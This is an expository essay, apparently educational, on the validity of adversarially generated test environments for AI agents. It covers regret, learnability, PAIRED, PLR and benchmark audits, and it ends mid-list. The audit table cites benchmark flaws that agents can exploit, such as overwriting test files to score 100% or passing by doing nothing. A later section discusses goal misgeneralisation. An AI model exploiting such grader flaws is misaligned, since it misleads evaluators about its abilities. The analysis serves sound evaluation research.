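# Validity of adversarially generated environments for measuring AI capability

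## From a test score to a claim about capability

An adversarial environment generator is a program that writes or selects test settings for AI systems according to how badly some AI system does in them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, built the first such generators to train agents, since an agent can learn from situations it handles poorly. Generators now also write hard tests for language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a database, a browser or a command line. Demand for these tests comes from saturation, which occurs when the leading models score so near the top of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that it no longer distinguishes between them. Generators can write harder tasks faster and more cheaply than people can. But the scores are hard to interpret, because a model can fail a generated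 task for reasons that have little to do with its capability.

### One failed task

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) extends τ²-Bench with a generator of hard customer-service tasks. In τ²-Bench, an agent must follow a company's written rules while serving a customer played by a second language model. The generator samples a sequence of tool calls, then one language model invents a customer and database records to fit it, and a stronger model rewrites the customer to be harder to serve. The full set of 278 tasks cost $725.

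One of the airline customers is Liam Cohen. In the easy version, he gives the agent his user ID and both booking numbers, moves a delayed New York trip to flights HAT500 and HAT600 via Chicago, pays with the card on file, adds two bags to another booking, and asks for a $50 certificate for the delay. In the hard version, he withholds the booking numbers and has a second New York booking that the agent must not change. He also insists on using a MasterCard that is not in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150, saying three people were delayed. Both versions have the same reference solution, which consists of ten tool calls. The agent passes if the final database matches the one those calls would produce.

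An agent that fails the hard version may have sent the $150 or changed the wrong booking, which would show that it lacks an ability any airline would care about. But the wording of the task could also cause a failure. Liam asks to add two bags in the easy version, but only asks about adding them in the hard one. If the simulated customer heard the price and moved on, a careful agent would add no bags and so couldn't reach the required end state. The hard version also omits the flight numbers. If the database held another one-stop connection through Chicago that day, an agent could book it, satisfy the customer and still fail.

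A low score could also result from how well the tasks suit a particular model. With the same simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.72 on the original airline tasks. On the generated tasks, which Gemini models had written, checked and hardened, Gemini fell to 0.34 and Claude only to 0.64. Claude may be better at handling difficult customers, or the tasks may target weaknesses that Gemini models share. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

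The problems with the bags and the flight numbers are conjectures, and Keren and colleagues took precautions against broken tasks. A helper agent, given a shuffled and partly masked list of the reference calls, had to complete each hardened task before it entered the set. They also read all 15 tasks that no tested agent had solved and judged every one valid. These checks make broken tasks less likely, but they can't rule out a broken task as the cause of any particular failure.

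### Terms, and what sets these tests apart

An *environment* is a task setting with a starting state, rules for what actions do, and a *grader*, which is the program, answer key or model judge that decides whether an attempt succeeds. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) represents a generated task as a tuple (x, v, Db⁰, π*), where x is the instruction, v is the grader (code that checks completion), Db⁰ is the starting database, and π* is the reference solution (a program that solves the task from that start). The tools define what actions do. A *level* is one concrete setting of an adjustable environment, such as one of the many layouts a maze program can draw.

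The *generator* is the program or model that writes or selects environments, and the *target* is the model whose performance the generator responds to. The target need not be the model tested later. A *capability* is a lasting property of a system that makes it succeed at a stated kind of task, including tasks of that kind that are not in the test.

How closely a generator follows its target varies. The link is loose in the airline tasks, where Keren and colleagues compared two models as rewriters and chose Gemini 3 over GPT-5.2. Gemini 3's rewrites cut two agents' success rates by 36 to 55 per cent, compared with 16 to 37 per cent for GPT-5.2's. When they extended the method to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code that calls the APIs of everyday apps, they explicitly named two models as targets for the hardening.

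Random generation has no target. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes four miniature internets built from fixed random seeds. Each model searches them under ordinary conditions and again with a single planted page forced to the top of its first search. The planted page is adversarial in content, but a fixed rule places it there whichever model is searching. A generator can also work from a written request. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that turns requests, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty, into working environments. It produced 1,040 of them for $80. The output is determined by the request and doesn't depend on any model's failures.

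Hand-written hard tests depend on their writers' idea of what is difficult, but the writers can usually say which ability they had in mind. The distinction between hand-written and automatically generated tests is less clear in cases like DynaBench. *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes DynaBench as a project in which people write items that fool current models. Although a person writes each item, the target model's response determines whether it succeeds, so DynaBench has much the same selection problem as a fully automatic generator.

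Small perturbations of existing inputs are a different matter. The same chapter defines the permitted changes to an item x as

{ x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε, sem(x′) = sem(x) },

the set of variants that lie within a distance ε of the original and keep its meaning. Because the meaning stays fixed, the correct answer carries over, and a model that solves x and fails x′ has shown a real inconsistency. A newly generated environment has no original to inherit an answer from. Liam Cohen's task falls somewhere between: the reference solution carries over, while the customer's requests and the database records have changed in substance.

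### What makes a test valid

The strictest account of validity comes from psychology. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Researchers more commonly rely on correlation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that scores on a language-model benchmark should correlate with scores on tests of similar things (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of different things (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both criteria to 56 benchmarks.

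The causal condition exposes flaws in generated tests that correlation can miss. If 30 tasks in a suite of 100 are impossible to solve, scores on the whole suite may still correlate with scores on a sound test of the same ability, because the other 70 tasks measure that ability. Yet no gain in ability would change the outcome on the 30 impossible tasks. This defect in the suite would cap scores at 70 per cent, and readers could mistake the cap for a limit of current AI.

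Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention* presents the causal condition as a diagram for AI benchmarks. Training data and architecture affect ability, while ability, item properties and prompt format affect the score. Validity fails when something systematically affects the score without acting through ability, for instance when a model has memorised test items. In this diagram, the benchmark's design determines the items. An adversarial generator adds an arrow from the target model's failures to the items, so a comparison between the target and a new model no longer uses items chosen independently of both.

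Whether a test treats two groups alike has a formal version, called measurement invariance, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take over from psychometrics:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is the score, ξ the ability, g the group that a system belongs to and F the distribution of scores. At equal ability, group membership should not change the expected scores. Sühr and colleagues mainly discuss tests designed for humans and given to language models, but they raise the same question about comparisons between models. With generated tests, the group of concern is the models that the generator targeted.

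None of this tells a benchmark's developer what to inspect on a Tuesday afternoon. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer two conditions that do. *Task validity* holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the capability in question. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader's verdict truly indicates success. Together they form a chain,

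capability ⇔ task success ⇔ passing verdict,

and each link can break in two directions. An able agent may face an impossible task, or an agent without the ability may find a shortcut. A grader may reject a correct solution (a *false rejection*) or accept a wrong one (a *false acceptance*).

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, adding a third part on how developers report results. The checklist covers, for example, whether agents can reach the answer files, whether an automatic solver has shown that the task works, and whether anyone has measured a model judge's accuracy. They wrote it by drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, then audited ten. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. The table gives their main new findings and one from CVE-Bench, which was not among the ten and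 which they used the checklist to repair.

| Benchmark and what it tests | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline service | An unchanged database counts as success on requests the agent should refuse | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software features | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Random test inputs vary in value, never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
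| WebArena, use of websites | Loose text matching and a model judge of unknown accuracy | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Live websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web software | A delay command in the log counts as an attack, whether or not it ran | 32.5% too high |

The do-nothing agent scored 38 per cent on τ-bench, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35. This case also shows that task validity and outcome validity are easier to define than to distinguish in practice. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as a failure of task validity but then list it under checks for outcome validity. Their project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and half marks for outcome validity. Either label can be defended, depending on how success is defined.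 If success on a forbidden refund means leaving the database unchanged, the idle agent succeeded without the ability being tested, which is a failure of task validity. If success requires recognising that the rules forbid the refund, the agent failed and the grader wrongly passed it, which is a failure of outcome validity.

Five of the six flaws in the table raise scores. People wrote or collected these benchmarks without filtering for tasks that models fail. A generator that keeps only the tasks models fail should shift the balance toward flaws that lower scores, because it discards tasks that models pass through an easy shortcut and keeps broken ones. Automatically built checks do contain bugs. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) reports that the code for 200 programmatically generated shopping environments passed 90.8 per cent of its unit tests. Bugs in the tests themselves caused 51 per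 cent of the failures, and only 10 per cent of the failures affected how the tools behaved.

### The argument in five premises

Someone who reads "this model fails 60 per cent of these environments" and concludes "this model is poor at serving difficult customers" relies on five premises. All five are harder to defend when the generator that produced the environments was rewarded for failures.

1. *The score describes a stated set of tasks.* Selection for failure returns an unrepresentative sample, so the failure rate in the sample can be far above the rate in the set that the tasks came from.
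2. *The difficulty comes from the named ability.* Ambiguous wording or sheer tedium earns the generator the same reward as a real test of the ability, provided that the model fails.
3. *The environment can be solved.* An impossible environment is the most dependable failure there is, and a search for failures will drift towards it unless the reward takes account of what is attainable, as regret (the gap between the best attainable result and the actual one) does.
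4. *The grader is right in both directions.* A false rejection looks exactly like a failure, so selection concentrates such errors in the finished test, while a false acceptance hides a real failure from the generator.
5. *The difficulty is not peculiar to the models used in generation.* A weakness that only the target has pays the generator as well as one that every model shares.

The inference from a low score depends on all five premises. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59 per cent. They are probably not independent, because the same search process weakens the case for all of them. If they tend to be true or false together, the chance is higher, though never above 90 per cent. If any premise is false, the model may well still be poor at serving difficult customers, but the low score is no longer a reason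 to think so.

A high score needs less supporting evidence than a low one. An agent that solves an environment by permitted means shows that the environment can be solved, and false rejections could only have lowered the agent's score. The score still doesn't establish whether the grader accepted wrong answers, whether the tasks required the ability being measured, or how well they represent the tasks of interest.

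## What the generator maximises: failure, regret or learnability

The simplest objective for a generator is to make the agent fail, and Keren and colleagues used this objective to choose the model that made their airline tasks harder. Because it favours impossible tasks, reinforcement learning researchers proposed two replacements, regret and learnability. Learnability is highest on levels that the agent wins about half the time. In theory, an impossible level scores zero on both measures. In practice, regret is hard to compute, and even a correct value can mislead.

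### Three rules for choosing levels

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the problem its name and its mathematical form. They begin with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the usual model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the whole situation. A POMDP specifies the actions A, the observations O, the states S, a transition function T that determines the next state, an observation function I that determines what the agent sees, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters, which feed into the transition function:

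⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩.

In their mazes, the free parameters are the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent. In a simulated robot, they might be extra forces on the joints, which can change at every time step. A complete setting of the parameters, written θ, gives one level. The developer supplies everything except θ. The generator takes the agent's current policy π (its rule for choosing actions) and returns a probability distribution over settings of θ.

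The simplest generator ignores π and draws θ uniformly at random, a technique known as domain randomisation. A minimax generator picks the θ on which π gets the lowest return, meaning the total reward it collects in a run. A regret-maximising generator picks the θ with the largest value of

Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π),

where U_θ(π) is the discounted return that π collects on θ, and π′ ranges over all possible policies.

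Each rule has a counterpart in decision theory for choices where the probabilities are unknown. Uniform sampling corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which the unknown cases are treated as equally likely. Minimising return corresponds to Wald's maximin principle, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. Maximising regret corresponds to Savage's minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest shortfall from the best available result is smallest. Dennis and colleagues prove a general link for finite environments. For every ranking of deterministic policies that meets two conditions, some rule for choosing levels reproduces it. The ranking must place policies with the same certain outcome equally, and it must never place one policy above another whose worst result is better than the first policy's best. A developer who chooses a generator's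 objective therefore also takes a position on what makes one agent better than another.

The three rules produced very different mazes. Dennis and colleagues used a grid with 169 free tiles, on which the generator placed an agent, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks. Random placement scattered the blocks and rarely formed corridors. The minimax generator walled off the goal. Only the regret-based generator kept lengthening the route to a goal the agent could still reach. In a second experiment, with a simulated hopping robot, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero as soon as the generator could apply full force, and kept the reward there.

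The trained agents then attempted mazes that a person had designed. Agents trained on regret-maximising levels solved a labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and a harder maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against the minimax generator solved the labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved the harder maze. Agents trained on random levels solved neither. These results show that maximising regret is a good way to choose training levels. The experiment did not address whether regret-maximising levels also make a good test.

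### What minimax regret guarantees

A minimax-regret policy, meaning one that minimises its largest regret, provably succeeds on every level where success is possible, if two conditions hold. First, every outcome must be either a success or a failure, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either class. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible.

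A policy that succeeds on every solvable level always has a regret smaller than the gap, G, because it loses at most the spread among successes on a solvable level and at most the spread among failures on an unsolvable one. A policy that fails at least one solvable level has a regret of at least G on that level, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

Dennis and colleagues give two examples in which the other rules select the wrong policy. In the first, one policy always scores 0, and another scores 100 on a solvable level and −1 on an unsolvable level. Maximin compares only worst cases, so it selects the policy that never succeeds. In the second, a steady policy scores 75 on each of five levels, which counts as a success, while each of five alternatives scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The alternatives average 80, so the principle of insufficient reason selects one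 of them, although each fails a level that the steady policy solves. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each alternative.

This guarantee is of limited use to a tester. It describes an agent that has finished training against the generator, while a tester usually has a fixed model that they don't intend to train. It also assumes that one policy can succeed on every solvable level, which is false whenever two levels look identical to the agent but require different actions. But the treatment of impossible levels carries over to testing, because if every system gets the same return on a level, regret there is zero and the generator gets no reward for choosing it.

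### Four levels

Suppose an agent faces four levels, each with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so its average return is its success rate. Level A is impossible, and level B is easy. Level C is hard, and bad luck defeats even the best player one time in ten. The agent wins level D half the time, though a perfect player would always win.

| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
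|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, impossible | 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 0 | 0 |
| B, easy | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C, hard | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 | **0.70** | 0.16 |
| D, even | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.25** |

A generator that maximises failure picks A, one that maximises regret picks C, and one that maximises learnability picks D. Without A, the failure-maximising generator would also pick C, so in this example regret mainly adds the knowledge that A can't be solved.

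*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) defines learnability as p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate, following earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. p is the chance that a run gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1−p is the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a single win-or-lose outcome. Learnability is practical to measure because it requires only the agent's own results, not knowledge of the best attainable return.

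That advantage has a drawback in a test, because a solvable level that the agent never wins has a learnability of zero, just like an impossible one. A suite built from the most learnable levels would therefore leave out the abilities that the agent lacks completely, which are often the ones a tester most wants to know about.

Learnability also can't distinguish an agent's inconsistency from randomness in the environment. A level decided by a coin toss gets the maximum score of 0.25, even though there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this by restricting their method to deterministic environments with win-or-lose outcomes. Tests for language-model agents rarely meet both conditions. If the simulated Liam Cohen agreed to pay for his bags in half of the runs and moved on in the other half, a faultless airline agent would succeed half the time, and the task would get the maximum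 learnability score.

When reward depends on speed, a generator that maximises regret favours the easiest levels that the agent fails. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent that reaches the goal in M steps out of a limit of T gets a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, a good player earns 0.91 on a level that takes 25 steps and 0.28 on one that takes 200. If the tested agent fails both, its regret is more than three times as large on the short level. Favouring such levels helps in training, because the agent gets problems just beyond its ability, but in a test it would reveal simple things the agent can't do and provide little evidence of how it copes with long tasks.

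### Estimating the best attainable return

The agent's return on a level is easy to measure, but the best attainable return isn't, because finding it requires solving the level optimally. Every practical system therefore estimates it.

Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, uses a second agent. They call the agent in training the protagonist and the second one the antagonist. Both play the same level several times, and the generator's reward is

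(the antagonist's best return) − (the protagonist's average return).

The generator and the antagonist both train to maximise regret, estimated as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. Both are therefore rewarded for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. On an impossible level the two agents score the same, so the generator gets no reward.

Now suppose that the antagonist, like the protagonist, scores about 0.2 on level C. The estimated regret of C drops from 0.7 to about zero, and the generator moves on to D. It passes over the level on which the protagonist loses the most because both agents share the weakness that C exposes. Two agents with the same design and training method could easily share weaknesses.

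PAIRED produces a minimax-regret policy if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the generator jointly make the best possible response to the protagonist. Without that coordination, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level at equilibrium, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak. They worried that an agent fixed in the antagonist role might stop learning, so they also tried two versions that gave the role to whichever agent was currently performing best. Both did worse than the original, which they attributed to the loss of coordination.

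Taking the antagonist's best run can instead overestimate regret. On a level decided by a fair coin, the antagonist has a 94 per cent chance of winning at least one of four runs, so the estimate will usually be about 0.5 although the true regret is zero. This doesn't happen in a maze with fixed rules, since even a lucky run proves that the level can be won.

PAIRED can also fail at the start of training. When Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that filled the grid tile by tile, their agents learned to solve only routes of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they kept. They suspect that the untrained tile-by-tile generator produced mostly impossible mazes. Both agents fail equally on those, so regret doesn't vary between them and the generator can't learn from it.

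Later systems mostly dropped the trained generator. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), as Rutherford and colleagues describe it, draws levels at random, runs the agent on them, scores each one, and keeps the high scorers in a buffer. It then trains the agent on levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used recently. ACCEL adds mutation, making small random edits to high-scoring levels and scoring the results. Neither system has a second agent, so both must estimate regret from the agent's own runs.

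The two usual estimates rely on the agent's value function V, which predicts the return that the agent will collect from the current observation o_t onwards. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the prediction, averaged over the T steps of a run:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t)).

Positive value loss (PVL) averages the occasions on which things went better than predicted:

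PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 ), with δ_t = R_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t).

Here R_t is the reward at step t, δ_t is the prediction error at that step, and λ controls how much weight later errors receive.

MaxMC and PVL both depend on V, the agent's prediction of its return. Suppose a game has a single move, a win returns 1 and a loss returns 0. The agent wins with probability p and predicts a return of v beforehand. On any level that it has won at least once, MaxMC equals 1 − v. PVL averages p(1 − v), because only wins exceed the prediction. If the predictions are accurate, so that v = p, MaxMC equals the failure rate, which is the regret whenever a perfect player would always win. PVL then equals p(1 − p), which is learnability rather than regret.

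But if the agent can't tell the levels apart from what it sees, it might predict 0.4 everywhere, roughly its average over the four levels.

| Level | True regret | MaxMC, accurate V | MaxMC, V = 0.4 | PVL, accurate V | PVL, V = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, impossible | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B, easy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | **0.57** |
| C, hard | **0.70** | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
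| D, even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.25** | 0.30 |

With the flat prediction, MaxMC can no longer separate B, C and D, and PVL ranks the levels by success rate, putting the easy level first. MaxMC can also give C the same score as A, because an agent that wins one time in five has an 11 per cent chance of losing ten runs in a row, which would leave R_max at zero.

### What the estimates select in practice

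Rutherford and colleagues checked the estimates against actual success rates in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that finds its way to a goal using laser range readings. They ran the best agent they had trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. Then they ran the agent on each level again and compared the estimates with the results.

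MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside those it sometimes failed. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because the robot sees only its immediate surroundings, which makes it hard to predict how a run will end.

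Averaged over training, agents won between 84 and 97 per cent of their runs on the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored in their buffers as high in regret, so a tester who used a PLR buffer as a set of hard levels would have been using mostly easy ones. Mean learnability in those buffers was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, runs the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability, p(1−p). The levels it kept had a mean learnability of 0.22 and a success rate of 59 per cent.

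To test whether regret itself is the problem or only the estimates of it, Rutherford and colleagues built an oracle that scored each level by 1−p and drew only from levels on which the goal was reachable. This score closely approximates exact regret, but it assumes that a perfect agent would win every reachable level. The oracle matched Sampling for Learnability on hand-designed levels and on a test made up of each agent's own worst levels. The same score performed poorly when they left in the unsolvable levels, because those levels dominated the selection.

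Without the filter, the oracle's score is the failure rate, so the whole benefit of regret in this experiment came from knowing which levels were solvable. In a grid, a path search can quickly show whether a level is solvable, but no such search exists for a customer-service task or a game written by a language model.

### Regret from hints

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, estimate regret for environments that consist of arbitrary Python programs. One language model plays both roles. As designer, it writes an environment together with a hint of a few sentences. As player, it attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The estimate is

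r̄(e | h) − r̄(e),

the average return on environment e with hint h minus the average return without it. The player with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. A large gap suggests that the environment can be solved and that the player can't yet solve it unaided. If the player fails even with the hint, the gap is near zero, as it should be for an impossible task.

In one generated environment, an audio-processing task, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65. But the gap depends as much on the quality of the hint as on the environment. A vague hint would leave the player at 0.2 on level C, making C look impossible. A misleading hint can lower the return. In the runs with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the average regret estimate stayed below zero for long stretches, although true regret cannot be negative.

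Overestimates of regret are harder to notice than underestimates. The designer's instructions ask for a hint that gives the key insight and the expected answer format without revealing the answer. If the environment never explains its answer format, a player who knows how to solve the problem may fail without the hint and succeed with it. The environment then gets a high regret score because an instruction is missing. A hint could also disclose a fact that no player could have worked out from the environment. The gap between scores with and without the hint would then be larger than any improvement the player could make.

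Sampling error adds to this, because with 16 runs on each side and success rates near one half, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18. Since Liu and colleagues replace negative gaps with zero, a useless hint would still get a small positive score on average.

The designer's reward also isn't based on regret alone. It gives a weight of 0.4 to the hint gap, floored at zero and rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a weight of 0.6 to a difficulty score. The difficulty score is highest when the player wins between 40 and 60 per cent of its unaided runs, and it falls linearly outside that range. So the larger part of the reward resembles learnability.

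If the band reward reaches zero at success rates of 0 and 1, the gap needs no rescaling, and every hint raises the player to the best attainable return, then level C scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58 under the mixture and level D scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.80. The designer therefore gets a higher score for writing D, although C has the higher regret. Under the same assumptions, a game decided by a coin toss, with a hint that does nothing, scores 0.6, while a game that the player always wins with the hint and never wins without it scores 0.4.

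Training with the mixture improved Liu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model from 50.2 to 58.3 on the average of eight benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. A version that instead rewarded the designer for environments whose results departed from the recent average for that skill reached 55.9. Because this comparison replaces the whole mixture, it doesn't isolate the hint gap's contribution. Most of the reward was tied to a success rate near one half, but late in the run only about a third of the designer's budget went to environments that the player won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

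### Regret that no agent can remove

Better regret estimates would not solve every problem, because training cannot remove some regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives −1. A policy designed for either maze alone would score 1, but an agent that has to handle both can do no better than choose at random, for an average of 0. Its regret in each maze is therefore 1.0 however long it trains.

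The problem comes from the maximum in the regret formula, which compares the agent with the best policy for that particular level θ. That policy acts as if θ were one of its inputs.

The generator might also have a collection of ordinary mazes to choose from, each giving a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. Regret on these can't exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will settle on the two T-mazes, offering each half the time, and stop offering the others. The agent has nothing left to learn from the T-mazes and never gets to practise on the mazes where it could improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

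An experiment with a simple game shows how maximising regret can prevent an agent from learning. The agent chooses among 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The correct lever is visible on some levels and hidden on others, where the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level gives an average regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level can never exceed 2. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), supplied with exact regret values, therefore trained the agent almost entirely on hidden levels. Afterwards, the agent failed even on visible levels.

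Their remedy is an algorithm called ReMiDi, which plays the regret game in rounds. After the first round settles, ReMiDi freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that the chosen levels can produce, removes those levels from the generator's options, and starts again on the rest. Each round leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and cannot raise the worst regret among the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agent guessed no worse on hidden levels and was perfect on visible ones. With a simulated half-cheetah robot, where some levels required an arbitrary action that the agent couldn't observe, PLR's agent scored −19 on ordinary running and ReMiDi's scored 321.

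Beukman and colleagues say that they designed these experiments to contain irreducible regret, and that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to reliably identify the levels that cause stagnation. They expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve and the environments become more complex.

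A T-maze used as a test caps every system's score, and an ordinary solvability check won't detect this because someone can produce a recorded run that turns the correct way and wins. Liam Cohen's missing flight numbers could cause the same problem. An agent that happened to book the expected connection would show that the task is solvable, even though no agent could pass it reliably. A tester needs to know whether a system that sees only what the tested system sees could succeed reliably, and regret in its usual form doesn't measure that.

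### The mouse and the cheese

Regret can be real, avoidable and correctly measured without reflecting a missing skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner and earn almost the same reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

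Abdel Sadek and colleagues show when ordinary training can produce a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the corner perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best return for finding cheese. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a fraction α of training levels and a fraction β of levels in later use are distinguishing. Because training is imperfect, assume only that it finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, a pure corner-seeker can qualify, and in later use its average return falls more than βC short of the best. For example, if 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.02, going to the corner lowers the mouse's average return in training by at most 0.01, which is too little for training to rule it out.

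Training for minimax regret closes this gap. A generator that maximises regret against a corner-seeking mouse will move the cheese away from the corner, where the mouse loses most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best average return under any distribution of levels in the space. The proof assumes that the agent observes which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the generator can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal. Agents trained with current regret-based methods did so less, though these methods didn't find a minimax-regret policy in every case.

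So a regret-maximising generator is good at finding mazes in which the mouse goes wrong, but it is less obvious what we can learn from them about its abilities. Suppose the best return on one of them is 0.9 and the mouse gets 0. The regret is 0.9 whether the mouse can't find its way through corridors or runs to an empty corner by the shortest route. Regret therefore doesn't distinguish benign failures, in which an agent no longer behaves capably, from malign ones, in which it capably pursues something that nobody intended. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite this distinction, which Paul Christiano drew in 2018.

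A tester could tell the corner-seeker from the lost mouse by checking the path the mouse took, or by running it again in the same maze with the cheese moved to the corner. In the second run, the corner-seeker collects nearly the full return and the lost mouse still gets nothing. Without one of these checks, the tester can conclude only that the mouse is bad at fetching cheese from these mazes. It would be wrong to conclude that the corner-seeker can't navigate them, because it crossed one by the shortest route.

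## What a score on the hardest levels estimates

A mouse may reach the cheese in 99 mazes out of 100 and still never reach it in a maze chosen to defeat it. The score from that maze is correct, but a reader who saw only that score would badly underestimate the mouse. Inferring a capability from a score assumes that the score describes a stated set of tasks, and researchers report at least four different quantities as performance on hard environments.

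Suppose an agent faces 10,000 solvable levels, all equally likely. It wins 95 per cent of its runs on 9,900 of them, half of its runs on another 99, and none on the last one.

| Quantity | How a tester obtains it | Value for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | Run the agent on random levels | 0.95 |
| Average success on the worst 1 per cent | Rank the levels by success rate and average the bottom 100 | 0.50 |
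| Worst case found | Search for a bad level and report the success rate there | Between 0.95 and 0, depending on the search |
| Search effort | Count the runs until the agent first fails | About 18 on random levels, 1 if the search begins at the worst level |

The average and the tail average depend on the agent and on the distribution of levels. The worst case found and the search effort also depend on the search, so a better search makes the same agent look worse. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 0.34 on the generated airline tasks is an average over whatever the generator produced. Nobody knows how common customers like the generated ones are, so the score doesn't estimate how the model would do with airline customers in general or with the most difficult 1 or 10 per cent of them.

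### The worst α per cent

The average over the bad end of a distribution is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and investors use it to choose portfolios. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, define it for a loss L as

CVaR_α = E[ L | L ≥ ℓ_α ],

where ℓ_α is the loss that only a fraction α of cases reach or exceed. If the loss on a level is the agent's failure rate there, one minus the CVaR is its average success on its worst levels, which is the figure that researchers in reinforcement learning report under the name CVaR.

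The CVaR is also the worst average that could result if the mix of levels changed, with no level becoming more than 1/α times as common as before. An agent that averages 0.50 on its worst 1 per cent of levels will therefore average at least 0.50 for any user who encounters the same levels in different proportions, as long as no level is more than 100 times as common as before. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR approaches the single largest loss.

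Rutherford and colleagues introduced CVaR as a test for agents trained on generated levels. Earlier work mostly tested such agents on a few levels designed by hand, which they considered arbitrary. It also left unexamined the main claim for these training methods, that they produce agents which cope with the worst solvable levels. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels on which the agent can reach the goal.
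2. Run the trained agent ten times on each level.
3. Select the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
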